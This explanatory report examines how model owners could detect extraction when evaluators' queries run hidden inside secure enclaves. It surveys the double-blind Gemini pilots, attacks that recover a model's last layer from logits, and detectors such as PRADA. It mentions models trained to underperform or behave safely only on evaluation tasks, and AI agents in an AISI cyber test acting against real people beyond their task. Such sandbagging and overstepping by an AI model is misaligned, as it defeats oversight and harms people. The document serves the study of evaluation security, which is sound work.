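# Detecting model extraction in AI evaluations when the model owner cannot see the queries

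## Testing a secret model with secret questions

In an external evaluation, people outside the company that built an AI model test what the model can do and how it behaves. The evaluator may be a government institute, a nonprofit or a university group. The company, or model owner, usually keeps the model's weights private. Weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. The evaluator therefore normally sends questions to an interface (an API) on the owner's servers and gets the answers back through it, so the owner can read every question.

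Some evaluators do not want the model's owner to read their questions. Engineers have developed another arrangement for them, which runs the model on the questions inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer with encrypted memory that even the machine's operator cannot read. This keeps the questions hidden from the owner and the weights hidden from the evaluator.

With enough of a model's answers, an evaluator could work out some of its parameters or train another model to behave like it. Both count as model extraction, and an owner who cannot see the queries would struggle to notice either. One proposed remedy is a detector, a program that both sides approve beforehand. It runs inside the enclave, reads the queries and checks whether they look like extraction.

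### What each side hides

A test question loses most of its value once a model has trained on it, because the model can then score well by recall, without the ability the question was meant to test. Researchers call this contamination, and it is common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. It also cites Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who showed that score inflation grows with the amount of contamination and the size of the model.

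Questions can leak without anyone cheating, because an API may log its traffic and a later training run may include the logs. Some owners offer "zero data retention", a promise to keep no record of a customer's queries. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that it is unclear whether evaluators get this option, or whether they could verify that the owner keeps the promise. Benchmark makers withhold some questions to limit this risk. The makers of ARC-AGI, a test made of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one.

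The other worry is deliberate gaming. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) raises the case of a developer that trains its model to underperform on particular evaluation tasks, or to behave safely only on those tasks. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the cars used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to detect the federal test, then changed how the emission controls worked. These inputs precisely tracked the test procedure, which was public. Gaming would be easier for an AI developer, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

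A leak could also do harm beyond spoiling the test, because questions that test whether a model can help someone break into a network or make a biological weapon may have to contain some of the relevant knowledge. Auditors may also have a commercial reason to keep their questions secret. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, suggest that auditors could more easily operate as private businesses if their prompts were intellectual property they could protect.

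The owner probably has several reasons to keep the model secret. Estimates that Bucknall and colleagues used in early 2025 put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars, and a thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying for that training. Companies and governments also consider protecting the weights important for national security and for preventing misuse. The model's design is valuable too. Algorithmic progress, to which better architectures contribute, has roughly halved the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months, so a competitor who learns the details saves a significant amount of money. Owners also have strong reasons to guard the version that evaluators often want, which has not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators want it because only that version shows the upper limit of what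 the model can do.

### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues put this standoff into set notation. Let $M$ be the model owner and $E$ the evaluator. Each has a set of information, $I_M$ and $I_E$, and the two may overlap. Within its own information each party has a private set, $P_M$ or $P_E$, that it wants to keep from the other, so that $P_M \cap I_E = \emptyset$ and $P_E \cap I_M = \emptyset$. Each also has a required set of things that it may demand from the other for the sake of the evaluation: $R_E$, a part of $I_M$, is what the evaluator needs from the owner, and $R_M$, a part of $I_E$, is what the owner needs from the evaluator. There is a privacy problem if

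$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad \text{or} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset,$$

in words, if one side needs something that the other wants to hide. If both intersections are nonempty, the privacy problem is mutual. (The paper's verbal gloss on the first formula swaps the two parties. The symbols are right.)

Suppose a government institute has 500 unpublished questions about handling pathogens, and a company has an unreleased model. The company's private set $P_M$ contains the model's weights, architecture and token probabilities. Token probabilities are the exact probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and the company keeps them private because they can reveal facts about the architecture. The institute wants them because they let it get statistically reliable results from fewer runs. They therefore also belong to $R_E$, so the first intersection, $P_M \cap R_E$, is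 nonempty.

$P_E \cap R_M$ is also nonempty, so the problem is mutual. The institute's private set $P_E$ contains the 500 questions. The company may have no interest in pathogens, but it has agreed to let the institute do things that its terms of use forbid for ordinary customers. It wants to know, preferably while the test is still running, that the institute is staying within the agreed bounds. The obvious way to find out is to read the query log, which consists of the questions.

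A model owner may want assurance even from an evaluator it trusts. The UK's AI Security Institute is one of the most trusted evaluators, but its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AI agents in one of its cyber tests took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work. The incident shows why an owner might want a stronger guarantee than the evaluator's good intentions, although it didn't involve copying a model.

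The second overlap in the example is less certain than the first. The institute needs the token probabilities, but the company needs only an assurance about the questions, and Bucknall and colleagues count assurances as a kind of information in their own right. If some mechanism could deliver the assurance without the log, $R_M$ would shrink to a statement like "nothing out of bounds took place", and the second overlap might disappear. It might also remain, because a statement computed from secret questions can itself reveal something about them.

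A model owner would prohibit model extraction, among other things. Bucknall and colleagues observe that token probabilities enable attacks that recover undisclosed facts about a model, such as its hidden dimension (the width of its internal layers). Their main answer is a comprehensive legal agreement. They add that, "more hypothetically", it may be possible to detect such attacks automatically from "the systematic sampling patterns required", but they give this suggestion only one sentence and offer no method or experiment to support it. An owner could at least try it with an ordinary API, because the queries pass through the owner's servers, which they do not do in an enclave.

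### Enclaves and attestation

An enclave must keep its contents hidden from the people who run the machine, and it must let users find out what software it is running before they entrust anything to it. Trask and colleagues describe how current hardware does both.

At the factory, the manufacturer (Intel for the TDX technology, AMD for SEV-SNP) burns different secret numbers into each processor. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing messages and a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes certificates that link the public keys to genuine chips. A valid signature therefore shows that a message came from a genuine chip, as long as the secrets have not leaked and the manufacturer has kept its own certification keys secure.

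Secrecy rests on a separate key. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a fresh memory-encryption key, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in RAM, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. A technician at the data centre who copied the memory would get ciphertext. (Attacks on the hardware itself can undermine this.)

This encryption doesn't protect against bad software inside the enclave, because a program running in encrypted memory could still send the evaluator's questions to the owner. The second mechanism, attestation, therefore matters just as much. As the enclave starts up, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. Engineers call this step measurement. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that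 changes if the file changes in any way. The hardware then signs the collected hashes to produce the attestation report.

Before sending any data, the user checks the report. It follows the signature back through the chain of certificates to the vendor, which rules out a forgery by the cloud company or the other party. It also checks that the report includes a nonce, a number the user has just supplied, because otherwise a dishonest operator could replay an old report from when the machine ran the expected software. Then it compares the hashes with the ones it expects. The report also contains a public key that the enclave generated at startup, which lets the user encrypt its data for that enclave alone.

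A hash alone shows that the enclave is running some fixed piece of software, but not which one, so users need to know which hash to expect. Trask and colleagues rely on reproducible builds for this. The developers publish the source code and set up compilation so that everyone who compiles it gets the same file, bit for bit, and hence the same hash. Users can compile the code themselves or leave it to someone they trust. If the published hash were false, a single honest person could expose it by rebuilding the software and posting the mismatch. The lowest layers, the processor's microcode and security firmware, are closed, so users have to take the vendor's word for them. This is a limited concession because the vendor already vouches for the signature, and because every customer gets the same firmware, so an operator cannot use it to single out one victim.

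The scheme covers only what the enclave measures. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's enclave-based AI service, it found that the system loaded configuration files after taking the measurement. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that an insider at Meta could have used such a file to load malicious code at startup without changing the hash.

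All of this protects one customer from a cloud company. An evaluation has two customers, who also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with the millionaires' problem, in which two rich people want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a short program that takes in two bank balances, outputs which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the code and check that the attested hash matches it, then each sends in a balance. A private evaluation can work the same way, with model weights and test questions as the inputs and a program that puts the questions to the model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype along these lines in *Attestable Audits*, for an auditor and a provider who do not trust each other, using the open-weight model Llama-3.1. If the model is proprietary, the code that runs it may also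 be secret, and the parties then need a way to approve code they cannot fully read.

### The double-blind pilots

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops the privacy software PySyft, first tried this kind of test across two organisations in 2024, with Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. They used public stand-ins for the secret model and questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the test ran GPT-2, a model from 2019, on five rows of a biology dataset. It took 28 minutes, all but 1 minute 11 seconds of which went on writing and approving the computation.

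Two years later, on 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced tests with real secrets, in which outside evaluators ran confidential prompts on its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside an enclave. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, present this as ending the choice between the evaluator handing over its prompts and the owner handing over its weights. AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit) ran the first of the two tests and the Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the second, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

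MLCommons, an organisation that maintains AI benchmarks, supplied AVERI's prompts from the reserve set of its safety benchmark AILuminate. It had obtained them from data providers under strict non-disclosure terms, and no model had ever processed them. The prompts were written to elicit hate speech, encouragement of self-harm, and help with violent crime, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The Singapore institute brought its own private set of prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context.

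The AILuminate test ran on a rented machine in Google's cloud with a single NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. Intel's TDX encrypted the main memory, and the H100 has its own confidential mode. In the general procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, one party launches and pays for the enclave, which gives it a single privilege, the power to switch the enclave off. Both parties request the signed hash. They may exchange mock versions of the model or the benchmark so that each can write code compatible with the other's. Each then uploads its code and private assets and reviews the other's code, which the other party may have partly redacted. Nothing runs until both approve, and they agree in advance who receives the result.

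Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5 percent and name legal agreements and code review as the bottleneck. Much larger models can also run this way, at least on one machine. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), written for a company that sells enclave hosting, describes a test of the 744-billion-parameter model GLM-5.1 on eight GPUs. The model ran about 7 percent slower in confidential mode, and about a third slower with tools attached that record its internal activations. The very largest models will need clusters of many machines, which Trask and colleagues leave to future work.

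The technical report describes the pilot's limitations. The plan was to run the model using only components from open-source libraries, which the evaluator could inspect or check against a list of permitted functions. Removing Google's proprietary components would have required too much engineering for the project, so AVERI could not inspect some of the code that handled its prompts. Google told AVERI this, and AVERI accepted it. The operating system inside the enclave is open source and its hashes are published, but outsiders cannot reproduce the individual builds because that requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

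The usual argument for enclaves is that breaking them would require the cloud company and the chip maker to collude. Here Google was both the cloud company and the model owner, and it was also part of the verification process. An evaluator worried mainly about Google seeing its prompts had to rely on Google for part of the proof that Google could not see them. This doesn't suggest that anything went wrong, but "cryptographic guarantee" is a generous description of the arrangement at the time.

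These gaps all concern the secrecy of the evaluator's prompts, whereas the model owner was exposed through the answers. In the framework's diagram, the enclave sends the evaluator aggregate metrics, and knowing what share of prompts drew harmful answers is of almost no use for copying a model. In the AILuminate test, however, AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the outputs, and its staff scored them. There may have been good reasons for this, since some evaluators will not leave it to a script to judge whether an answer about self-harm or explosives crosses a line. But the evaluator then has full answers paired with its own prompts. Such pairs can be used for distillation, the training of another model on the target model's answers, and OpenMined confirms that Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

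The report describes no extraction detector. The omission did Google little harm because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was a small model whose answers anyone could already buy through a public API. It would matter more with an unreleased model, or with the version without safeguards that evaluators often request. Google's right to review the evaluation code would do little to reveal extraction, because a loop that sends prompts to a model and collects the replies looks the same whatever the prompts are for.

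But an enclave can also run agreed programs other than the test itself. The 2026 forum post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes a system in which two parties sign a program, the program processes private data, and a fixed filter limits the output to as little as one bit per run. One suggested use is for an AI company to monitor customers' traffic for a few agreed dangers without being able to read it. If the program were instead an extraction detector running on an evaluator's prompts, the model owner would get a yes or no instead of a log. Could such a program do the checking that the owner no longer can?

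## What an evaluator could copy from a model's answers

An evaluator might copy a model for at least three different purposes: to recover its parameters, to build a substitute that makes the same decisions even if its parameters differ, or to teach one of the model's abilities, such as writing code, to a model of its own. Each purpose requires a different kind of answer from the model, and the number of queries ranges from a few dozen to over a hundred million, so what a detector should look for depends on the purpose.

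### Recovering the parameters

The field began with small models. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked the prediction services that companies such as Amazon and BigML sold at the time. A customer sent in a list of numbers describing, say, a loan applicant, and got back a label with a very precise confidence value. The easiest target was logistic regression, which computes its confidence from an input $\mathbf{x}$ with $d$ features as

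$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\beta)}}.$$

The attacker knows $\mathbf{x}$ and $f(\mathbf{x})$ and wants the $d$ weights in $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $\beta$. Undoing the exponential turns every answer into a linear equation:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\beta = \ln\frac{f(\mathbf{x})}{1-f(\mathbf{x})}.$$

So $d+1$ answers to independent inputs give as many equations as unknowns, and the attacker can solve them with ordinary algebra. For the yes-or-no models in the experiments, this took 41 queries on average. Copying a somewhat larger model on Amazon's service took 1,485 queries and about two and a half minutes. The researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. The inputs could be random,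 and the attacker could send them all in one batch.

This kind of algebra doesn't carry over to a whole language model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, give several reasons, including the size of these models and their use of tokens (words or pieces of words) as input. But they did find a way to recover the last layer.

That layer takes the model's internal list of $h$ numbers, where $h$ is the hidden dimension, or width, and multiplies it by a matrix $\mathbf{W}$ to get a score, called a logit, for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary. The model then converts the scores into probabilities and picks its next token. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. The LLaMA models, for instance, have widths between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000.

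Suppose an attacker sends $n$ different prompts and puts the resulting $n$ lists of scores side by side in a matrix $\mathbf{Q}$. Every list is a mixture of the same $h$ columns of $\mathbf{W}$, so

$$\operatorname{rank}(\mathbf{Q}) \le h,$$

which means that $\mathbf{Q}$ cannot contain more than $h$ independent lists, however large $n$ becomes. The attacker keeps adding prompts until new lists stop contributing anything independent, and the count at that point is the width. For the open model Pythia-1.4B the count levelled off at 2,048, its true width. A standard decomposition of $\mathbf{Q}$ then gives $\mathbf{W}$ itself, up to multiplication by an unknown $h \times h$ matrix.

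Commercial APIs did not hand out complete lists of scores. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it also let users add a "logit bias" to the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues used a large bias $B$ to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to the token $R$ that was already the likeliest. All five log-probabilities contain the same unknown constant, which disappears when one is subtracted from another. If $z$ stands for a score and $y$ for the log-probability that the API returned,

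$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B.$$

(The paper prints the last sign as a minus, which doesn't fit its definition of $y_i$.) Each query therefore yields four scores. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one complete list takes 12,500 queries. A model of width 1,024 needs more than 1,024 lists, or about 13 million queries.

This roughly matches what Carlini and colleagues report for OpenAI's model ada, which has that width. They used fewer than 20 million queries, which cost $4. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the width, which OpenAI confirmed, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost between $2,000 and $8,000.

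OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper's suggested defences include removing the logit bias, adding noise to the scores, and refusing queries that combine the bias with log-probabilities. The attack is about ten times cheaper when an attacker can use both.

An evaluation could remove the need for millions of queries. They were necessary because the API showed probabilities for only five tokens at a time. With complete lists of token probabilities, slightly more than 2,048 lists were enough for Pythia-1.4B. A model computes such a list for every token it writes, so 500 answers of 100 tokens each produce 50,000 lists, several times the width of any LLaMA model. An evaluator who received all these lists could probably work out the model's width and last layer from an ordinary test, and a detector that reads queries would find nothing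 unusual.

The owner would do better to restrict the output. The method requires scores for more than $h$ different tokens, so it fails if the enclave releases only the probabilities of options A to D in a multiple-choice test. Those probabilities may be all the evaluator needs for its statistics.

A model's width gives some indication of its total size, which companies often keep secret. But Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the layer itself and no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer.

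### Matching the model's decisions

A substitute can behave like the target model without having the same parameters. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines fidelity as how closely the substitute matches the target. A high-fidelity substitute also copies the target's mistakes. A copier who cares only about performance on some task doesn't need to reproduce those mistakes and may prefer to avoid them.

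An evaluator could do this with labels alone. Tramèr and colleagues withheld the confidence values, the obvious defence against their equation-solving attack, and still obtained models that agreed with the target on more than 99 percent of possible inputs. This took up to 100 times as many queries, which would mean about a million at worst for the small neural network above. In some of these attacks, the attacker uses earlier answers to choose each new query, concentrating on inputs near the boundary where the model's decision changes.

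A safety evaluation might test whether the model refuses each request. If the enclave releases a pass or fail for each question, the evaluator could use these labels to train an imitation of the model's refusals. One reason to want such an imitation is to evade the original, as Tramèr and colleagues discuss for spam filters and malware detectors. Someone with a good copy can practise against it in private. The boundary between what a language model refuses and what it answers is complicated, so a few thousand labels would probably give only a rough copy, though I know of no measurement of how rough.

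### Distilling the model's abilities

To distill a target model, a copier needs the text of its answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. The copier doesn't need the target's parameters, and the model trained on the answers (the student) can have a completely different design.

A small number of good examples can improve a model substantially. Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, each with a reasoning trace (the working a model writes out before its final answer) from a Gemini model. On a competition paper of 30 mathematics problems, the open model went from 8 correct answers to 15. The researchers had selected the 1,000 examples from about 59,000 with Gemini traces, and 1,000 chosen at random helped much less. A copier would therefore need closer to 59,000 queries, unless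 they knew beforehand which questions would help the most. The open model was also already strong, so the traces may have mainly trained it to make longer and better use of mathematics it knew. A model without that knowledge would probably gain less.

The amount of data also depends on how much of the model's ability the copier wants. Diao, Gai and colleagues distinguish copying one ability from copying a model's general helpfulness in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026). Copying general helpfulness typically takes far more data because the queries have to span many subjects. Evaluations tend to concentrate on one ability. A thorough test of hacking skill, for example, produces a collection of worked break-ins, which is also what someone would want for training a model to hack. There is demand for such data. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic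 accuses the Chinese company Zhipu of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading US models.

### The reported campaigns

In February 2026 three American companies described large-scale attempts to distill their models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of holding over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign against Gemini. OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives, but the published extracts give no count. The site Just Security quotes OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek employees wrote code to "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways".

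The numbers have grown since. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers further cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* gives the report's figures for Moonshot, and The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives those for Alibaba.

| Accused | Target | Reported volume | Source |
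|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | Gemini | over 100,000 prompts | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| DeepSeek | Claude | over 150,000 exchanges | Anthropic |
| Moonshot | Claude | over 3.4 million exchanges | Anthropic |
| MiniMax | Claude | over 13 million exchanges | Anthropic |
| Moonshot, May to July 2026 | Claude | over 23 million exchanges | The Next Web |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | Claude | over 151 million exchanges | The Jerusalem Post |

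These are accusations by companies against their competitors, and the counts measure traffic, not how much any student learned from it. The NSA, CISA and FBI have since made similar accusations in a joint advisory (2026) that refers to billions of tokens.

Several of the campaigns tried to copy the models' reasoning. Google normally shows users only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, and the attackers tried to get the full version by instructing the model to keep its "thinking content" in the user's language. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the full reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which let DeepSeek use the grades as a reward signal in training.

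An evaluator may be able to get a model's full reasoning traces simply by asking for them. Testing whether the model reasons deceptively is a good reason to request them, and the owner may agree.

### Which warning signs remain in an enclave

The companies could see who was sending the queries. Anthropic identified who ran the February campaigns from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure details, sometimes with help from other companies that had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. The metadata on Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted its product roadmap. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for accounts whose usage is out of proportion to their subscription, and for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage.

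Almost none of this helps when the only user is a known evaluator in an enclave. The owner already has the evaluator's name on the contract, has no other accounts to compare, and learns nothing from the payment. Timing is hardly more useful, since a benchmark program normally sends its questions as fast as the machine can take them. Knowing who the evaluator is does help in that the owner can sue and the evaluator can't come back under a new name the next day, but the owner would still need evidence for a lawsuit.

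The remaining signals are the volume and content of the queries, which a program inside the enclave can read. Content mattered in the real campaigns. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Such a prompt looks harmless on its own but becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic lists heavy volume "concentrated in a few areas" and "highly repetitive structures" among the hallmarks of distillation.

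Benchmark queries can resemble distillation queries. A benchmark's makers choose a few areas, write many questions on each and often put them all in the same template. Many tests also ask the model to reason step by step. A detector trained to recognize distillation among ordinary customers might therefore flag an honest evaluation.

Some newer defences don't transfer to evaluations either. The method of Diao and colleagues correlates the randomness in a model's answers to similar queries from different accounts, so extra accounts provide less new information. In the simplest version, the error bound for a distiller with $K$ accounts that each send $T$ queries normally shrinks like $1/\sqrt{KT}$, but with the defence it shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. An evaluator has one account, so $K = 1$ and the two expressions are equal.

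The three US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. In an evaluation, this would spoil the measurement, and the evaluator could not tell whether the owner was protecting the model or gaming the test. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that, on early evidence, its new methods had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. That reduction was against networks of fraudulent accounts, so it is little evidence of how well the methods would work against a single customer whose queries Anthropic cannot see.

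### How much leaves the enclave

Evaluations are small compared with most of these campaigns. HumanEval, a coding benchmark, has 164 problems. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has 1,319 test questions, and MMLU, a general-knowledge test, has about 14,000. Recovering a layer through a top-five interface would take millions of queries, several hundred times the number of questions in MMLU, so a simple cap on the number of queries would prevent it.

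A cap works less well against distillation. GSM8K alone has more questions than the thousand examples in *s1*. Evaluators often ask each question several times to average out random variation. Ten attempts at every MMLU question would produce about 140,000 exchanges, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

But the number of questions matters only if the answers leave the enclave. If a test has 500 questions, each marked right or wrong, and the enclave releases only the total, there are 501 possible results. That is at most 9 bits of information, too little to train a useful model. Releasing a mark for each question gives 500 bits, which is still tiny, though these are the labels that someone copying the model's decisions wants. Releasing full answers of 1,000 tokens each gives 500,000 tokens of training text. If the evaluator also receives the probability of every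 token in the vocabulary at each step, and the vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, as GPT-4's does, the output grows to 50 billion numbers.

Even if the evaluator receives only a total score, the parties would have to agree on a minimum number of questions, a maximum number of runs and a fixed format for the result. Without such limits, an evaluator could submit one question at a time, and each total would then be a label for that question. A score with many decimal places could also carry extra information, much as the precise confidence values did in 2016.

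Some evaluations can't rely on scores alone because people have to read the answers, as AVERI's staff did in the Gemini pilot. As a compromise, a program could grade everything inside the enclave and release a small random sample of transcripts for people to check. Fifty transcripts are much less useful than 5,000 to someone copying the model, but the evaluator also learns less from them about rare failures.

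Once full transcripts leave the enclave, they can be used to train a student model, and the evaluator's intent in asking the questions doesn't affect how much the student can learn from the answers. A detector that reads queries can't change that. It could at most catch an evaluator who asks for more than the test requires, for instance by adding thousands of extra questions or by choosing questions for their training value.

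## How detectors find extraction in a stream of queries

Most extraction queries look harmless on their own, so detectors usually analyze queries in batches. A batch, or window, might be the last hundred queries from one account. The detector turns each query into numbers, computes a score for the whole window and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold.

The designs differ mainly in what they compare a window of queries with. The oldest design below compares a client's queries with each other, several later ones compare them with the model's training data, and the newest compares them with a sample of honest queries. Nearly all the work before 2026 protected image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. A language model has no such classes, which limits how much of the older work could apply to an evaluation.

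### PRADA and the distances between queries

In the late 2010s, someone copying an image classifier often started with a few real pictures and generated the rest. The attacker's program changed a picture's pixels by a fixed step, sent the result to the model and used the answers to choose the next changes. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) built a detector that looks for signs of this in the distances between queries. They expected the distances between honest queries to roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), as distances between random points in a bounded space do. Pictures generated in fixed steps lie at a few fixed distances from earlier ones, which puts spikes in the curve.

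PRADA handles each client's queries in order:

1. The target model assigns the new picture to a class.
2. PRADA measures how far the picture is from the client's earlier pictures in that class and records the smallest distance.
3. To save memory, it keeps the picture for later comparisons only if this distance is large enough. The cutoff is the mean minus one standard deviation of the distances for the pictures it has already kept.
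4. Once it has recorded more than 100 distances, it drops any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean and tests whether the rest look normal.
5. If the test score falls below a threshold, it raises an alarm. It repeats the test at every new query.

Step 4 uses the Shapiro–Wilk test, which computes

$$W = \frac{\left(a_1x_{(1)}+\dots+a_nx_{(n)}\right)^2}{(x_1-\bar{x})^2+\dots+(x_n-\bar{x})^2}.$$

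Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the recorded distances, $\bar{x}$ is their mean and $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest. The constants $a_i$ depend on the expected value of the $i$-th smallest of $n$ normally distributed values. $W$ lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 if the sorted distances follow the pattern of a sorted normal sample, and spikes lower it.

PRADA raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.96 on a model that reads handwritten digits. It caught two attacks after 120 and 130 queries. The first 100 queries in each were real pictures, so it needed only 20 or 30 generated ones to detect the attack. It caught a third attack only after 5,560 queries because the first 5,000 were random.

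Traffic signs were harder. At the highest threshold that gave no false alarms, PRADA missed one attack completely because the attack used large steps, and the resulting distances happened to fit the bell curve. Raising the threshold to 0.94 caught it after 440 queries, with false alarms in 0.1 percent of the honest batches. The false alarm rate excludes one honest client, a simulated car that sent 30 photographs of each sign as it drove closer. Photographs of the same sign are close together and far from those of other signs, so the distances didn't fit the bell curve and PRADA raised many false alarms. A benchmark that asks each question in several wordings would probably produce the same pattern.

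A more serious weakness is that an attacker doesn't have to generate queries. In the Knockoff attack, the attacker sends ordinary photographs from another collection and trains a copy on the answers. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested PRADA on such an attack, using pictures from one standard collection (CIFAR-100) to copy a classifier trained on another (CIFAR-10). With the threshold set to let 95 percent of honest queries through, PRADA also let through 95.5 percent of the attacker's, so it did no better than chance. An attacker can likewise distill a language model using only ordinary questions.

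### Comparing queries with the training data

*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes VarDetect, a detector meant to also catch extraction that uses natural pictures. VarDetect relies on an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a list of 32 numbers, called a latent vector, and then rebuilds the picture from it.

The autoencoder learns from the private pictures that the owner used to train the target model and from copies of them mixed with random noise. Training pushes the latent vectors of the originals towards the point where every coordinate is 0, and those of the noisy copies towards the point where every coordinate is 5. This is meant to make any unusual picture land away from the training data, even though the autoencoder was not trained on an attacker's queries.

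In use, VarDetect keeps each user's last 100 queries and converts them to latent vectors. It then measures how far apart these vectors and those of the training data are, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and raises an alarm if the MMD exceeds a threshold. The 2026 detector below also uses MMD.

Pal and colleagues tried this on classifiers for clothing, traffic signs and house numbers. They simulated three attackers: one sent random pixels, one sent slightly altered real pictures, and one sent unrelated photographs. With a threshold of 0.5, VarDetect caught all three on every classifier and let honest users through. At 1.0, it missed the attacker who sent unrelated photographs on two of the classifiers. At 0.25, it also flagged honest users who sent the traffic-sign classifier pictures of real signs of kinds missing from its training data. An evaluator who asks about something new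 could be flagged for much the same reason.

Mei and colleagues' own detector, account-aware distribution discrepancy, does without an autoencoder and uses the target model's internal features. These are the numbers that the classifier computes from a picture just before it chooses a class. After training the classifier, the owner stores the mean $\mu_c^r$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_c^r$ of these features for each class $c$. (A covariance matrix describes how widely the features spread and how they vary together.) For each account, the detector keeps the features of the latest $N$ queries, usually 16 or 32, and groups them by the class that the model predicted. It computes the same two statistics for each group, $\mu_c^a$ and $\Sigma_c^a$, and compares them with the stored ones:

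$$d_c = \lVert \mu_c^r-\mu_c^a\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left[\Sigma_c^r+\Sigma_c^a-2\left(\Sigma_c^r\Sigma_c^a\right)^{1/2}\right].$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two means. The second compares the spreads and is zero if they match ($\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal). The window's score is the average of $d_c$ over the classes, weighted by the number of queries in each class. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system answers with a random label.

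Comparing queries with the training data one class at a time protects honest users with narrow interests. A user who sends only pictures of three of the ten digits looks odd next to a training set with all ten, but those pictures may still look normal for their own classes. When Mei and colleagues used a single overall comparison, the detector did poorly on such users. Many evaluators would also send narrow sets of queries.

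The detector also moves each query's features partway towards the centres of the classes to which the model assigns high probability. This makes it less likely to flag legitimate users' pictures that have, say, a different background or resolution. In the CIFAR test that PRADA failed, the full version let through 0.03 percent of the attacker's queries.

*FDINET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) also uses the target model's features. It measures each query's distance from a few typical training examples, called anchors, and trains a second classifier to recognise attacks from these distances. It can raise an alarm after 50 queries.

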